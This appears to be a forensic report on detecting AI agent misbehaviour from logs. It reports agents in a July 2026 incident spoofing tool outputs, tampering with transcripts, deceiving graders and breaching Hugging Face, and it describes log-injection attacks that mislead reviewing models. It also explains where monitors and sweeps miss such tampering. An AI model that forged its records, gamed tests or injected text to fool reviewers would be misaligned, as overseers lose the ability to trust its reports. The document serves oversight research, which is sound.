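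### Ten planted runs among 10,000

The same problem affects any detector that looks for something rare. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 agent sessions, and 10 of them contain planted activity. A detector catches 90% of the planted sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It produces 9 true alarms and, from the other 9,990 sessions, about 100 false ones. In general,

precision = *bT* / (*bT* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

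where *b* is the base rate (the share of sessions with planted activity), *T* the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate. Here the precision is about 8%, so a reviewer would have to open roughly 12 flagged sessions to find one real case. At 20 minutes each, the 109 alarms would take about 36 hours.

Catching all 10 planted sessions would raise precision to only 9%. Reducing false alarms helps far more. For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. A second detector with the same error rates could check the flagged sessions, leaving about 8 true alarms and 1 false one. This works only if the two detectors make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both read the same log.

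Error rates also depend on whether the detector flags individual tool calls or whole sessions. If it wrongly flags 1% of tool calls, and the errors are independent, about 99% of benign sessions with 460 calls will contain at least one false alarm.

Accuracy is a particularly poor measure of a detector when the events it looks for are rare. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) warns that a system with 99.99% accuracy may still raise too many false alarms to be practical. In a graph with 800,000 nodes, a detector with that accuracy makes 80 errors. If 50 of the nodes are malicious, a detector that never raised an alarm would make only 50 errors, so it would be slightly more accurate.

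### Defences and their measured effect

In published studies, researchers have made hostile activity look normal to anomaly detectors, so a low anomaly score is not reliable evidence that an event is harmless. Most available defences focus on reducing the noise around such events.

Grouping similar alerts is one of the more effective methods. Xiao and colleagues grouped processes with similar activity and treated frequent ones as likely false alarms, which reduced Nodlink's false-positive rate from about 25% to about 10%. An analyst could also check one process per group, which cut the work by two-thirds. Grouping suits repetitive agent noise, but harmful activity can be repetitive too. In the mining attack, Nodlink correctly flagged 27,329 nodes that came from only 112 distinct programs or files. Using frequency to group alerts for review would be safer than using it to dismiss them.

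NoDoze protects its baseline by counting an event at most once per computer per day, so repeating an action a thousand times on one machine barely makes it look more normal. Hassan and colleagues do not report how much this rule helps by itself. The rule would also need adjusting for agents, because if every short-lived sandbox counts as a computer, 1,000 agents that each do something once will add 1,000 to the count. Counting once per operator or experiment would prevent that.

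Another option is to raise fewer alarms and trace outward from them. *ORTHRUS* (2025) reports that its system reduced the number of nodes needing manual inspection by several orders of magnitude compared with five other systems. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on the mining attack, Orthrus averaged nine correct and nine false alarms, which would be plenty to start an investigation, but in a run they examined more closely, this caution left it with no correct alarms.

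Combining weak signals can also help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that correlating several signals revealed the July intrusion, and that responders then separated real impact from decoys. The disclosure gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many harmless combinations staff had to check.

### Detectors trained on human users

The evidence so far suggests that a detector trained on people's activity will work poorly on agents, although none of these evaluations tested that directly. On Xiao and colleagues' Windows test machine, the five detectors averaged an AUC of 0.87 when trained on data from that machine, 0.60 when trained on data from a real user's computer, and 0.49 when trained on Linux data. On Linux, however, training on Windows data instead raised the average from 0.51 to 0.64, apparently because the Windows records were more varied. Variety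 in the training data may therefore matter as much as how closely the data match the system being monitored.

Agents differ from office workers in ways that could confuse a detector. They can issue commands in rapid bursts and run many copies in parallel, and they often write new scripts with names that no allowlist contains. Even when the users are people, changing activity can cause many false alarms. On a computer where new programs, files and addresses appeared every day, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless items even without an attack.

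The Cloud Security Alliance writes that traditional detection tools struggle with agents. Elastic, which sells security software, responds that its existing rules target the kinds of steps used against Hugging Face, such as stealing credentials and moving between clusters. Both could be right, because a rule against reading a password file applies equally to a person and an agent, whereas a model of normal working hours or typing speed does not. But Elastic's argument does not establish how often its rules would have caught the agents or raised false alarms.

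Training on agents' own sessions seems more promising. Sandboxes that start from the same image have a more uniform background than employees' computers, and an operator can run the same task hundreds of times to collect validation data. By Moon and colleagues' formula, more validation data should reduce false alarms. The operator would still need enough variety in the sessions, because even identical requests can leave different traces. The operator would probably also have to repeat the training after changing the model or harness.

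The operator must also check that the training sessions are free of misleading activity. In July, many agents learned from a shared message board how to spoof tool calls, and a detector trained on their sessions might have treated spoofing as normal. Reviewing a random sample by hand would help, but it can easily miss rare behavior. If 1 session in 1,000 contains planted activity, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

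## Language models as readers of logs and transcripts

Most anomaly detectors score events by how unusual they are. A language model can also read the text of a log and judge whether a command, its output and the agent's explanation fit together. Staff shortages and labor costs give security teams a reason to want this help. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) cites industry estimates of 1.8 to 4 million unfilled cybersecurity jobs and reports that labor takes up 80% of the budget of a security operations center, the team that monitors an organization's systems.

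The agent whose actions are logged may have written much of the log's text, and that text can mislead a model that reads it.

### Reviewing a record in parts

Giving a model the whole record and asking what went wrong works poorly. Sun and colleagues estimated that one of the DARPA logs contained 32.8 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, far more than the 128,000 that GPT-4o could accept at a time. They cite a test in which GPT-4o's accuracy at finding a relevant fact fell from 98% to 70% as the text around it grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Newer models accept longer inputs, but many of the July 2026 transcripts contained millions of tokens each.

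A more reliable review has four steps:

1. Split the record into parts that the model can read reliably. Let the parts overlap a little, so that a command and its result do not end up in different ones.
2. Ask the model one defined question about each part. "Could this command have produced this output?" is easier to answer consistently than "Is anything suspicious here?"
3. Require an entry number and an exact quotation for every finding. An ordinary program can then check that the quotation is in the record, which catches invented evidence.
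4. Check a random sample by hand, including some parts where the model found nothing. Otherwise, the check reveals false alarms but not misses.

Splitting a record can separate evidence that only makes sense together. SHIELD, Sun and colleagues' system, addresses this by using its first findings to search for related events. It divides a log into 30-minute windows, keeps at most the three most abnormal, and merges repeated events into single lines with counts. A language model picks out suspicious commands, and SHIELD collects up to 500 events connected to them. The model then reads these events alongside a profile of normal activity, lists the malicious files, processes and addresses, names the stages of the attack, and writes a narrative. For a log of 9.5 million events, this last step took 90 seconds, and the model cost about five cents.

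SHIELD had very high precision on the DARPA data but missed many malicious items. Its recall, the share of malicious items it found, was 32% in one dataset (15 of 47), 55% in a second (68 of 123) and 96% in a third (723 of 756). In the second dataset, 50 of the 55 misses involved the same command, which the log recorded without arguments, so the model had too little information to recognize it as malicious.

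The model's false alarms could look convincing. On a different dataset, it flagged a harmless program because somebody had downloaded it with a Windows tool that attackers often use, and then treated all related activity as part of the attack. A reviewer who read only the model's narrative would have had little reason to doubt it.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed the July intrusion

Hugging Face used language models both to notice the intrusion and to investigate it. Models helped sort its security alerts, and staff then ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real impact from decoys. Hugging Face reports that this took hours instead of the usual days.

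Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) later gave a fuller account. According to its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the attackers had taken over a sandbox outside both companies and used it as a base. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agent logs from that sandbox. They recovered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13 and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. They matched the actions to shell commands and to submissions for the test the agents were taking, then compared them with Hugging Face's own logs from its data-processing machines and API.

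This cross-view comparison was unusual because the more detailed record came from the attackers' side. The agents had administrator rights in the outside sandbox and could have edited its logs. Hugging Face's platform logs provided a check on any action that reached its systems, although the agents had also gained high-level access to some of those machines. Actions that stayed within the outside sandbox may have had no second record.

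The comparison is also a way to separate impact from decoys. If a command in the sandbox log has a matching entry in the platform logs, it reached Hugging Face and may have had an effect. If there is no match, the command may have failed, or the platform may not have logged it. Hugging Face does not explain exactly how its models separated the two. It published its disclosure before it knew whose agents were responsible, so calling activity a "decoy" was partly a guess about intent, and some of that activity may have been failed attempts.

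The agents had split up and encrypted many of their payloads, and an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, helped staff decipher most of them. A person can check a decryption quickly, because a wrong one normally produces gibberish. Judgments that an action had no impact need much more checking, and Hugging Face gives no error rate for them. The total of 17,600 is a minimum, because staff retrieved only some of the logs.

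Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It now advises other organizations to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. METR had similar trouble with filters in its investigation until OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without them.

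### METR's sweeps of the transcripts

METR's researchers used about $400,000 worth of model time, or roughly $300 per transcript. Their main method was the sweep, in which GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript for one kind of behavior. They ran twelve sweeps, including searches for attacks on Hugging Face, deception of humans and tampering with transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol read each context window, the stretch of text that an agent's model could use at one time. It listed the most relevant entries, if there were any, and explained what was happening in each. It also rated each entry's importance from 1 to 5 and justified the rating. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and random samples of the others, looked up passages in the transcripts, and wrote a summary. The researchers read selected passages themselves.

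The results depended heavily on the question asked. An earlier sweep for deception did not detect spoofed tool calls, although some of the transcripts contained them. METR found the spoofing while following up on that sweep, then added a sweep specifically for transcript tampering. Further analysis of the new sweep's results produced the 96 confirmed transcripts. The new sweep still missed some known cases, which METR thinks is mainly because spoofing often involved complicated background processes that GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to follow.

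Sweeps can also raise false alarms. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits, but METR thinks only three to six are genuine. A person can read all ten hits, but METR did not have time to read much of the analysis for at least three of the other sweeps.

### Why the published example was recognizable

The "SPOOFTEST" output that METR published was easy to recognize as false. The command included a pause and an instruction to print "REAL", so a genuine result would have shown exactly that text and taken at least as long as the pause. The published output met neither condition.

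A reviewer can apply the same reasoning to other commands by asking a model to predict the possible outputs and the shortest plausible duration before it reads the result. In another test that METR describes, a spoofed command should have created a file, but no file appeared. The model can therefore also check later log entries for evidence of whether an expected file exists.

This works best for simple commands. Nobody can predict the exact output of a large test suite, so a false "all tests passed" may look normal. The timing check needs a record of how long each command took. METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, and the published evidence that the command returned early seems to be the agent's remark in its reasoning. Without that remark, the wrong text would have been the only clue. A harness that records the duration of every call would make the timing check possible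 without relying on such remarks.

### How much activity the transcripts covered

A search cannot find evidence in a missing transcript. METR based its estimate of how much was missing on 100 random messages from the board, excluding file fragments, which an analysis agent tried to trace to their source.

The agent found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, it found the agent that had probably written the message or the script that sent it, but not the action. In three of these cases, the message came after the transcript ended, and in two, a container reset had removed the relevant activity. One message could not be traced to any agent.

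From these results, METR estimates that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts include a little over 90% of it. The second estimate is based on 93 matches in a sample of 100, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%. A separate calculation from the timing of resets suggested that the agents had lost 3–4% of their activity after finding the board, which is consistent with the sample.

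The same method had exposed a serious gap in METR's transcripts earlier in the investigation. METR then had about 285 transcripts and could find the writers of only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. In a larger check of around 300 messages, OpenAI traced 25% and estimated the true coverage at roughly 30%. It then gave METR the much larger set of transcripts. Without this check, METR might have treated a minority of the activity as the whole incident.

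The difference between three and six also shows that failing to find a message's source does not prove that the source is missing. In the final sample, such failures would make coverage look lower than it was. Other limits would make it look higher. An agent that never posted on the board could not appear in the sample, so the 90% figure does not cover everything agents did during the week.

### Checking reconstructed times

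METR also had trouble establishing the order of events, because it had only approximate start and end times for each transcript. It looked for places where an agent had learned the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date or by receiving a fresh reply from a web server. A program checked that each time came from a relevant tool call and fitted the order of the transcript. METR then estimated the times of messages between these points by assuming every message took equally long.

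If message 40 is known to have come at 10:00 and message 60 at 10:10, the method allows 30 seconds per message and places message 45 at 10:02:30. But if message 44 was a build that took eight minutes, and the other 19 steps shared the remaining two minutes equally, message 45 came at about 10:08:25. The estimate is then almost six minutes early, even though both known times are correct.

To test its method, METR asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. METR had found ten of the times in the transcript, and these were correct to within a few seconds. The other ten were estimates, which were correct to within a few minutes. Ten estimates are too few to rule out occasional large errors. If a quarter of all estimates were much worse, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time.

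In a larger test, METR removed known times one by one, estimated each from its neighbors, and compared the estimate with the real value. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered the places where times are easiest to estimate. METR warns that estimates near the start or end of a transcript, or far from a known time, may be off by hours.

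These times are good enough to show which day a technique spread or which agents were active together, but not whether a command skipped a pause of a few seconds. They also depend on text that tools returned, which some agents could falsify. METR's consistency checks would catch a date that did not fit the transcript, but might miss a time that was wrong by a minute.

### From 96 cases to an estimate of the total

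If reviewers know a sweep's recall and precision, they can correct its count:

estimated cases = flagged cases × precision / recall

If METR's sweep found 80% of the spoofed transcripts and raised no false alarms, the true number would be 96 / 0.8 = 120, or about 9% of the transcripts instead of 7%. With the same detection rate, if 10% of the 96 flagged transcripts were false alarms, the estimate would fall to 108.

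METR does not report its sweep's recall, so the 80% is an assumption. Reviewers could measure recall by adding known examples to copies of the transcripts and repeating the sweep. If the model found 20 of 25, its measured recall would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 59% to 93%. The corrected total could then range from 103 to 162. The examples also need to resemble real cases, since crude ones would inflate the measured recall.

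Another method is to run two independent sweeps. Suppose a second model correctly flagged 90 spoofed transcripts, including 72 of the original 96. The first model therefore found 72 of the second model's 90, which again suggests a recall of 80% and a total of 120. This calculation assumes that the models make independent mistakes. If both have trouble following background processes, they will miss the same cases, and the estimated total will be too low.

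Checking unflagged transcripts by hand is the most direct approach, but it takes a lot of reading. If 24 of the 1,204 unflagged transcripts contained spoofs, a random sample of 100 would include about two on average. Even readers who noticed every spoof in the sample would have a 12% chance of finding none.

None of these methods can count spoofs that leave no sign in the transcript. Every test of recall uses examples that someone can recognize, so it can correct the count only up to the number of transcripts with detectable spoofing. The results would be the same whether undetectable spoofing occurred in 0 transcripts or 500. METR acknowledges that sufficiently successful tampering might not be detectable from the transcript.

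Evidence about *U* has to come from elsewhere, such as the host's process records. METR also had the message board, where agents announced their successes. It saw no message claiming more ambitious tampering, but it did not search thoroughly.

### Errors by the reviewing models

METR's analysis agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One agent invented differences between two sets of data, and another left a large part of the data out of an early chart. An agent told to look for anything interesting found some useful examples of conflict between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up on closer inspection. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, so the researchers could not check everything.

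Some classifier errors were miscounts. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to build a database of the board's messages, which had about 110,000 entries, although the board contained only a little over 70,000 messages and files. METR thinks many of the extra entries were messages that agents tried and failed to post. A transcript can record a failed attempt in as much detail as a success, so a reviewing model needs to check that an action succeeded before counting it.

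More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. For example, one analysis agent described the code change that an agent had passed off as network diagnostics, but did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, which METR asked to review the same behavior, suggested that the first account might have *overstated* the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change and the code's owner might have approved it too.

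METR found no evidence that either analysis agent had intentionally played down the deception. A transcript describes events in the agent's own words and gives its reasons alongside its actions, so a close reader may come to accept those reasons. Asking the same model again did not help in this case, since the second copy had the same tendencies and read the same material. Reviewers could show a model only the commands and their effects until it has given its assessment, then reveal the agent's explanations. A reviewing model from another developer might also help, although METR could not compare the two approaches.

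METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people could not have done a similar investigation in the available time without AI. This suggests using models to find passages and people to judge the important ones. The main risk is then that the models miss important passages, so people never review them.

### Log injection against people and models

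Log injection means placing text in a log field to mislead a person or program that reads the log. It has long been a problem for human readers. A log viewer may treat some characters in a field as formatting, which can make one entry look like two or hide part of an entry. The stored data remain in the log, and a viewer that displays every character shows them.

A model reads its instructions and the log as one stream of text, so it may treat part of the log as an instruction or a trusted comment. Ordinary intruders can often influence only a few log fields, such as the username in a failed login. An agent writes far more of its own transcript, including commands, code comments and explanations of its work.

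Sun and colleagues tested SHIELD against mimicry by adding between 1,000 and 4,000 fake events to a DARPA log, which they call "log injection". SHIELD's results did not change with 1,000 fake events. With 4,000, its true positives fell from 15 to 14 and its false positives rose from 0 to 3. This is good evidence that SHIELD tolerates noise in that dataset, but the test did not include text addressed to the model.

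Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested such text in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. They generated artificial security logs and added misleading text to 120 malicious entries in each test. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then had to classify the entries, summarize them or recommend a response. The table shows how often the text succeeded, averaged over four types.

| Defence | Classification | Summary | Recommended response | Average |
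|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 27% |
| Labeled fields and a warning not to trust them | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| Labels, warning and a keyword filter | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13% |
| Labels, warning and a fixed set of answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

Summaries were the most vulnerable. The most effective type of text succeeded in 96% of undefended summaries and in 38% when the model had to choose from a fixed set of answers. Most of the undefended summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, rather than calling it harmless outright. A monitor that checked only for an explicit verdict of "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

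The averages also hide large differences between types of text. The best-known type never succeeded in classification, while another succeeded in 68% of undefended cases. An operator who tested only the best-known type might conclude that the model was safe. A simulated reader that Pandey and Bhujang built from earlier research predicted that the best-known type would succeed 92% of the time. Results for one model are therefore a poor guide to another, and GPT-4o mini is now an old model. The logs were also artificial, so the exact rates may not apply to real systems.

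A language model that reads logs and has tools may run commands planted in those logs, as well as write a bad summary. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) placed commands in cloud logs and asked eight models to diagnose faults from them. The test system intercepted every dangerous command before it ran. When the models had permission to fix problems, the share of trials in which they tried to run the planted command ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o tried in 52.5% of trials.

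Telling the models to report their findings without making changes reduced how often they ran commands to 30% for Llama and to less than 2% for every other model. However, Shah did not measure whether their reports were accurate, so this instruction may do little to help a reviewer whose main task is to write an accurate account.

Noticing the planted text was not enough to prevent harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected it in 115 of 160 trials and never ran the planted command, but it tried other dangerous commands in 31 trials. Some models also followed logs of any kind too readily. Llama tried dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials with harmless logs, some of which described already completed repairs.

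### Defences that do not depend on the model

Shah also tested filters meant to detect planted instructions before a model reads them. Microsoft's filter and an open-source one each detected 1 of 32 examples, and Google's detected none. All three detected the same text when Shah removed the surrounding log entries. A filter's success on isolated examples is therefore weak evidence that it will protect a model that reads logs.

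Escaping is a more dependable first step. The program that displays or passes on a log converts special characters in each field into visible text, so a field's contents cannot be mistaken for the boundary between entries. This prevents most formatting tricks against human readers. A false sentence can still mislead a model after escaping, as the results for labeled fields suggest.

Typed fields reduce the amount of free text. An exit code can be a whole number, a duration a number of seconds, and a status an entry from a short list. If the logger rejects anything else, these fields can't hold a message to the reader. Their values can still be false, so it also matters who supplied them.

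| Field | Who determines the content | Room for a message to the reader? | How a reviewer can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation in the transcript | Agent | Yes | To decide what to check |
| Command in the transcript | Agent | Yes | To compare with the process record |
| Command output | Programs in the sandbox | Yes | To compare with saved files or a repeat run |
| Program arguments in the host's process record | Agent, though the host records them | Yes | To establish what ran |
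| Start time and processor time from the host | Host | No | To test claims about when and how long a program ran |

The host accurately records the command-line arguments in a process record, but the agent may have chosen every word in them, including file names. A reviewing model should therefore rely on them only as evidence of what ran.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend showing the source of each field and requiring a model to cite the fields that support any finding that an event is harmless. They also want any recommendation to take no action to be backed by evidence that a program can check. Similarly, a model reviewing an agent's work could be barred from accepting "all tests passed" based on the transcript alone. It would also need either a process record from the host showing that the tests ran for a plausible time, or the result of a repeat run in a clean sandbox.

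Shah's advice limits the damage when a model is misled anyway. A log reader should have only the tools it needs, a person should approve any command that changes a system, and a separate program should block dangerous commands. Read access is normally enough for reviewing finished transcripts. The reviewing model also should not be able to close a case by itself, because a misleading summary could otherwise end an investigation before anyone opens the log.

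## How much weight a log can bear when its subject can edit it

An investigator who has checked a log for tampering still has to decide how far to rely on it. Forensic examiners have long had the same problem with suspects who controlled their own computers. In *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, Casey (2002) concluded that the uncertainty of a log entry usually can't be calculated, because nobody knows how clock errors, disguised origins and possible tampering combine. Casey instead proposed seven rough levels of certainty.

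| Level | State of the evidence | Description |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | It contradicts known facts | Incorrect |
| C1 | It is highly questionable, for example because entries are missing or there are signs of tampering | Highly uncertain |
| C2 | There is one source, without protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain |
| C3 | The sources are harder to tamper with, but there is too little evidence for a firm conclusion, or there are unexplained inconsistencies | Possible |
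| C4 | The evidence is protected against tampering, or several independent, unprotected sources agree | Probable |
| C5 | Several independent, protected sources agree, with small uncertainties such as lost data | Almost certain |
| C6 | It is tamper-proof and unquestionable | Certain |

Casey knew of no digital evidence that deserved a C6 rating. Ratings can also change during an investigation. For example, a signed log entry starts at C4 but falls to C1 if there is any indication that someone has compromised the log.

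One of the paper's examples is a 1995 murder case in which the suspect claimed to have been at work. The alibi depended on when somebody had last configured a network device. The device had no clock and took the time from a computer the suspect controlled, which investigators had failed to seize. Casey rates the recorded time C2, because there was no sign of forgery but the suspect could easily have changed it. Nobody could confirm the alibi, and the suspect was convicted.

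### Three records on the scale

A log inside the container that the agent can edit, such as a shell history, deserves a C2 rating for the same reason as that device. Adding a second log that the agent's account can edit does not raise the rating to C4, because the two logs are not independent.

A transcript that the harness writes outside the sandbox is harder to rate, because its parts have different origins. The harness receives each command from the model, so its record of what the model requested can reach C4. The output comes from inside the sandbox, so it stays at C2 without other evidence. Casey's table does not distinguish between protecting an entry before it is stored and protecting it afterward, although Casey warns that people can fabricate an entry at the time of the event. For agents, it makes sense to rate commands and outputs separately.

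Some of the July 2026 agents could also falsify the recorded command, so C4 would be too generous for those transcripts. The 96 with confirmed spoofing belong at C1, at least for the spoofed entries. Lowering the other 1,200 or so to C1 because they are in the same collection seems too harsh. C3 fits them better, since tampering took considerable effort but agents sometimes managed it. Most of the transcripts also had gaps, which the table lists as a reason for C1, but it would be more reasonable to apply that rating only to the period around a gap, especially to any claim that an agent did nothing during the gap.

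The third record is a transcript that agrees with an outside platform's log. When Hugging Face compared the logs from the attackers' sandbox with its own, neither source was fully protected from the agents. An action that appears in both logs deserves C4 if the agents could have edited at most one of the two entries. It would deserve C5 only if they could not have edited either log. An action that appears only in the sandbox log stays at C2.

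These ratings apply only to data, because people can draw wrong conclusions from reliable data, as Casey points out. For example, the record of what the agents did in the July attack is well supported, but it fits two explanations of their motive. In a passage that Schneier reproduces, Hugging Face says it believes the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions from the company's production systems. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked.

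### The strict position

The strict position is that a log an agent can edit is only the agent's own account of what happened. This position draws on an old argument about how to control untrusted programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It focused mainly on the "malicious user", someone who has legitimate access and writes programs to take control of the machine. An agent with a command shell also has legitimate access and can write such programs, whatever its intentions.

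The study recommends a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. It sets three requirements:

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because checks that a user can alter provide no security.
- It must always be invoked. A program that can skip the checks becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other requirements itself.
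- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Otherwise, nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer whose hardware checked that each program stayed within its own area of memory. The hardware suspended this check whenever the operating system acted for a program, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system as part of the mechanism did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify.

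Anderson's requirements are for access control, but they are also a demanding test for a logger. The agent must be unable to alter the logger or its entries, every relevant event must pass through the logger, and somebody must be able to verify both conditions. *The agents used better integrity primitives*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies this test to the July incident. It argues that an agent able to replace the program that runs its tool calls is not under a tamper-proof monitor, so its transcript is evidence of what probably happened but not the verifiable record that a true audit trail would provide. The essay adds that METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

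The agents had a similar problem on their message board, where any of them could post under any name. After one agent suspected that a message was a forgery, another began to sign its messages with a cryptographic key. By the end of July 13, at least 19 agents had posted public keys, and the board held 429 signed messages out of roughly 63,000. Signing only partly solved the problem, because the agents trusted each key the first time they saw it, and at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

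Courts have sometimes trusted computer records because no person made the entries. In a 1999 Missouri case that Casey discusses, the court considered telephone records uniquely reliable for this reason. That reasoning holds only if the person under investigation had no control over the computer that made the records. It does not apply to a log that an agent can edit, so investigators should test such a log as they would a witness's account.

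The strict position is right about what such a log cannot prove, but very few records would pass its test. An agent in an ordinary sandbox cannot reach a process record made by the Linux host, but the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, far more than the operating system that Anderson rejected as too large. An audit system can also fail to record events when it is overloaded. Investigators who discarded every record that failed this test would have almost nothing left. The three requirements are more useful for designing a logger than for deciding whether to read an existing log.

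The essay's remedies would not produce certainty either. One is to have a program outside the agent's reach sign each tool call in a forward-secure hash chain, but a signed log can still preserve false output. Another is remote attestation, in which a machine proves to another machine what software it started with. This does not establish what happened afterward.

### Unprotected logs that helped investigators

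The case for still using writable logs is that they often contain the best leads available. The tampering experiments found that these logs are difficult to falsify consistently, and failed attempts can themselves be evidence. Several investigations in 2026 also depended on unprotected agent logs.

The most detailed account comes from OALABS (Open Analysis), a group of security researchers. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes how an intruder broke into a server belonging to a friend of the group and used it to attack others. The intruder had installed full copies of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on the server. Before cleaning it up, the owner downloaded the intruder's working directory, which contained more than 1,000 agent sessions, with prompts, tool use and the models' reasoning. There were so many sessions that the researchers had Claude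 write a program to help analyze them.

When the researchers put the sessions in chronological order, they found that some were not the intruder's. The Claude installation had belonged to a software developer, who used it for website design and other harmless projects. File timestamps showed months of use before the break-in. According to the logs, somebody compromised the developer's server on February 2, 2026, and copied all of it to a host the intruder controlled on February 16. An investigator who assumed one person had written every prompt could have blamed the developer for the attacks.

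The logs also helped to identify the intruder. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the intruder asked Claude to edit a résumé containing a full name, location and education history, and later confirmed a home IP address to the agent. From this and other evidence, the researchers believe the intruder is a young man in Addis Ababa. The other evidence matters because someone can paste another person's résumé, and an IP address can mislead too. Casey describes a case in which investigators searched a suspected hacker's home and found only an innocent person whose computer had been compromised.

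The sessions and other files documented break-ins at at least 14 companies. For each break-in, Claude drafted a report that estimated what the stolen data might be worth, but nothing in the logs confirmed that the intruder made any money. On Casey's scale, a break-in documented only in this directory is C2, even if several files describe it, because the intruder controlled all of them. The victim's own records could raise it to C4.

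Similar finds suggest that this was not an isolated case. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (2026) describes an exposed server with more than 13,000 files, whose operator used Claude Code and OpenClaw to attack many victims. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a large collection of prompt logs that coding agents had left on computers. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers had accidentally exposed the material online.

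The subjects of all these investigations were careless. The intruder in the OALABS case ran the agents on somebody else's server, where the owner could copy everything. Intruders who delete their logs or keep them on their own machines are missing from such collections, so these cases cannot show how often writable logs survive or how often they are accurate. The cases are also weak evidence about agents that falsify their own records, because the people instructing the agents had the main reason to hide something, and the published accounts describe no attempt to alter the logs.

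Still, the cases show that an unprotected log can be useful, even to clear a suspect. In a harassment investigation that Casey describes, login records seemed to show that the main suspect was connected during one incident. The system had failed to record a logout, so the session appeared to last more than five days. Process accounting logs showed no programs running under the suspect's account and pointed to another user. Both records were only C3, since an intruder with administrator rights could have altered either, but comparing them corrected a serious mistake.

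### Entries that count against their subject

The two positions conflict less if investigators consider the content of an entry as well as who could have written it. The weight of an entry depends on how much more often it appears when the event happened than when it did not:

likelihood ratio = P(entry | event happened) / P(entry | event did not happen)

The new odds that the event happened are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent writes "all tests passed" in 95% of sessions when they passed and in 40% when they did not. The entry multiplies the odds that the tests passed by only about 2.4. Suppose also that the agent's notes mention reading a forbidden answer file in 50% of sessions when it read the file and in 0.5% when it did not. That entry multiplies the odds that the agent read the file by 100, although both entries are in the same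 editable file and both rate C2.

How far a log entry can be trusted depends on why the agent wrote it. An agent may benefit from falsely reporting success, but rarely from falsely confessing. The July agents' open discussion of cheating therefore deserves more weight than their recorded test results, which they wanted a grader to believe.

This rule has exceptions. A model may describe an action that it only planned or imagined, and where several agents can write to one log, one of them could put an incriminating entry under another's name. An investigator should also be careful about guessing an agent's interests. A record of failure could serve an agent that wanted to avoid further work, even though it looks like an admission. An incriminating entry is still a good reason to look for a matching process record or network connection.

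### What it means to find no tampering

If a search finds no tampering, there may have been none, or the search may have missed it. Anderson made a similar point about "tiger teams", which test a computer's security by trying to break in. If a team fails, according to the study, the system's security is unknown, because the result depends heavily on the team's skill and another team might succeed.

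"Unknown" is too pessimistic when somebody has measured how well the search works. Casey (2025), in *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, teaches examiners to weigh their observations, including an absence of findings, under competing hypotheses. If *b* is the initial probability of tampering and *d* the probability that the search detects it, and the search raises no false alarms, then

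P(tampering | none found) = *b*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *bd*)

Suppose *b*, the probability of tampering before the search, is 10%. If the search detects 80% of tampering, a clean result reduces that probability to about 2.2%. If it detects 20%, the probability falls only to 8.2%, and if it cannot detect the kind of tampering involved, the probability stays at 10%.

False alarms also make a clean result less informative, because fewer honest logs receive one. If a search had the same error rates as the professionals who looked for evidence removed from a disk, a clean result would reduce a 10% probability of tampering to about 6%. That is somewhat reassuring, but hardly enough to clear an agent of something serious.

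Searching many sessions can put an upper limit on how common tampering is. If a perfect search finds no tampering in 300 randomly chosen sessions, the true rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the search detects only half the cases, the limit rises to about 2%. Neither figure covers methods the search could never detect. The sessions must also resemble those the operator cares about, because agents that had no reason to tamper in an easy test may behave differently when the task is impossible.

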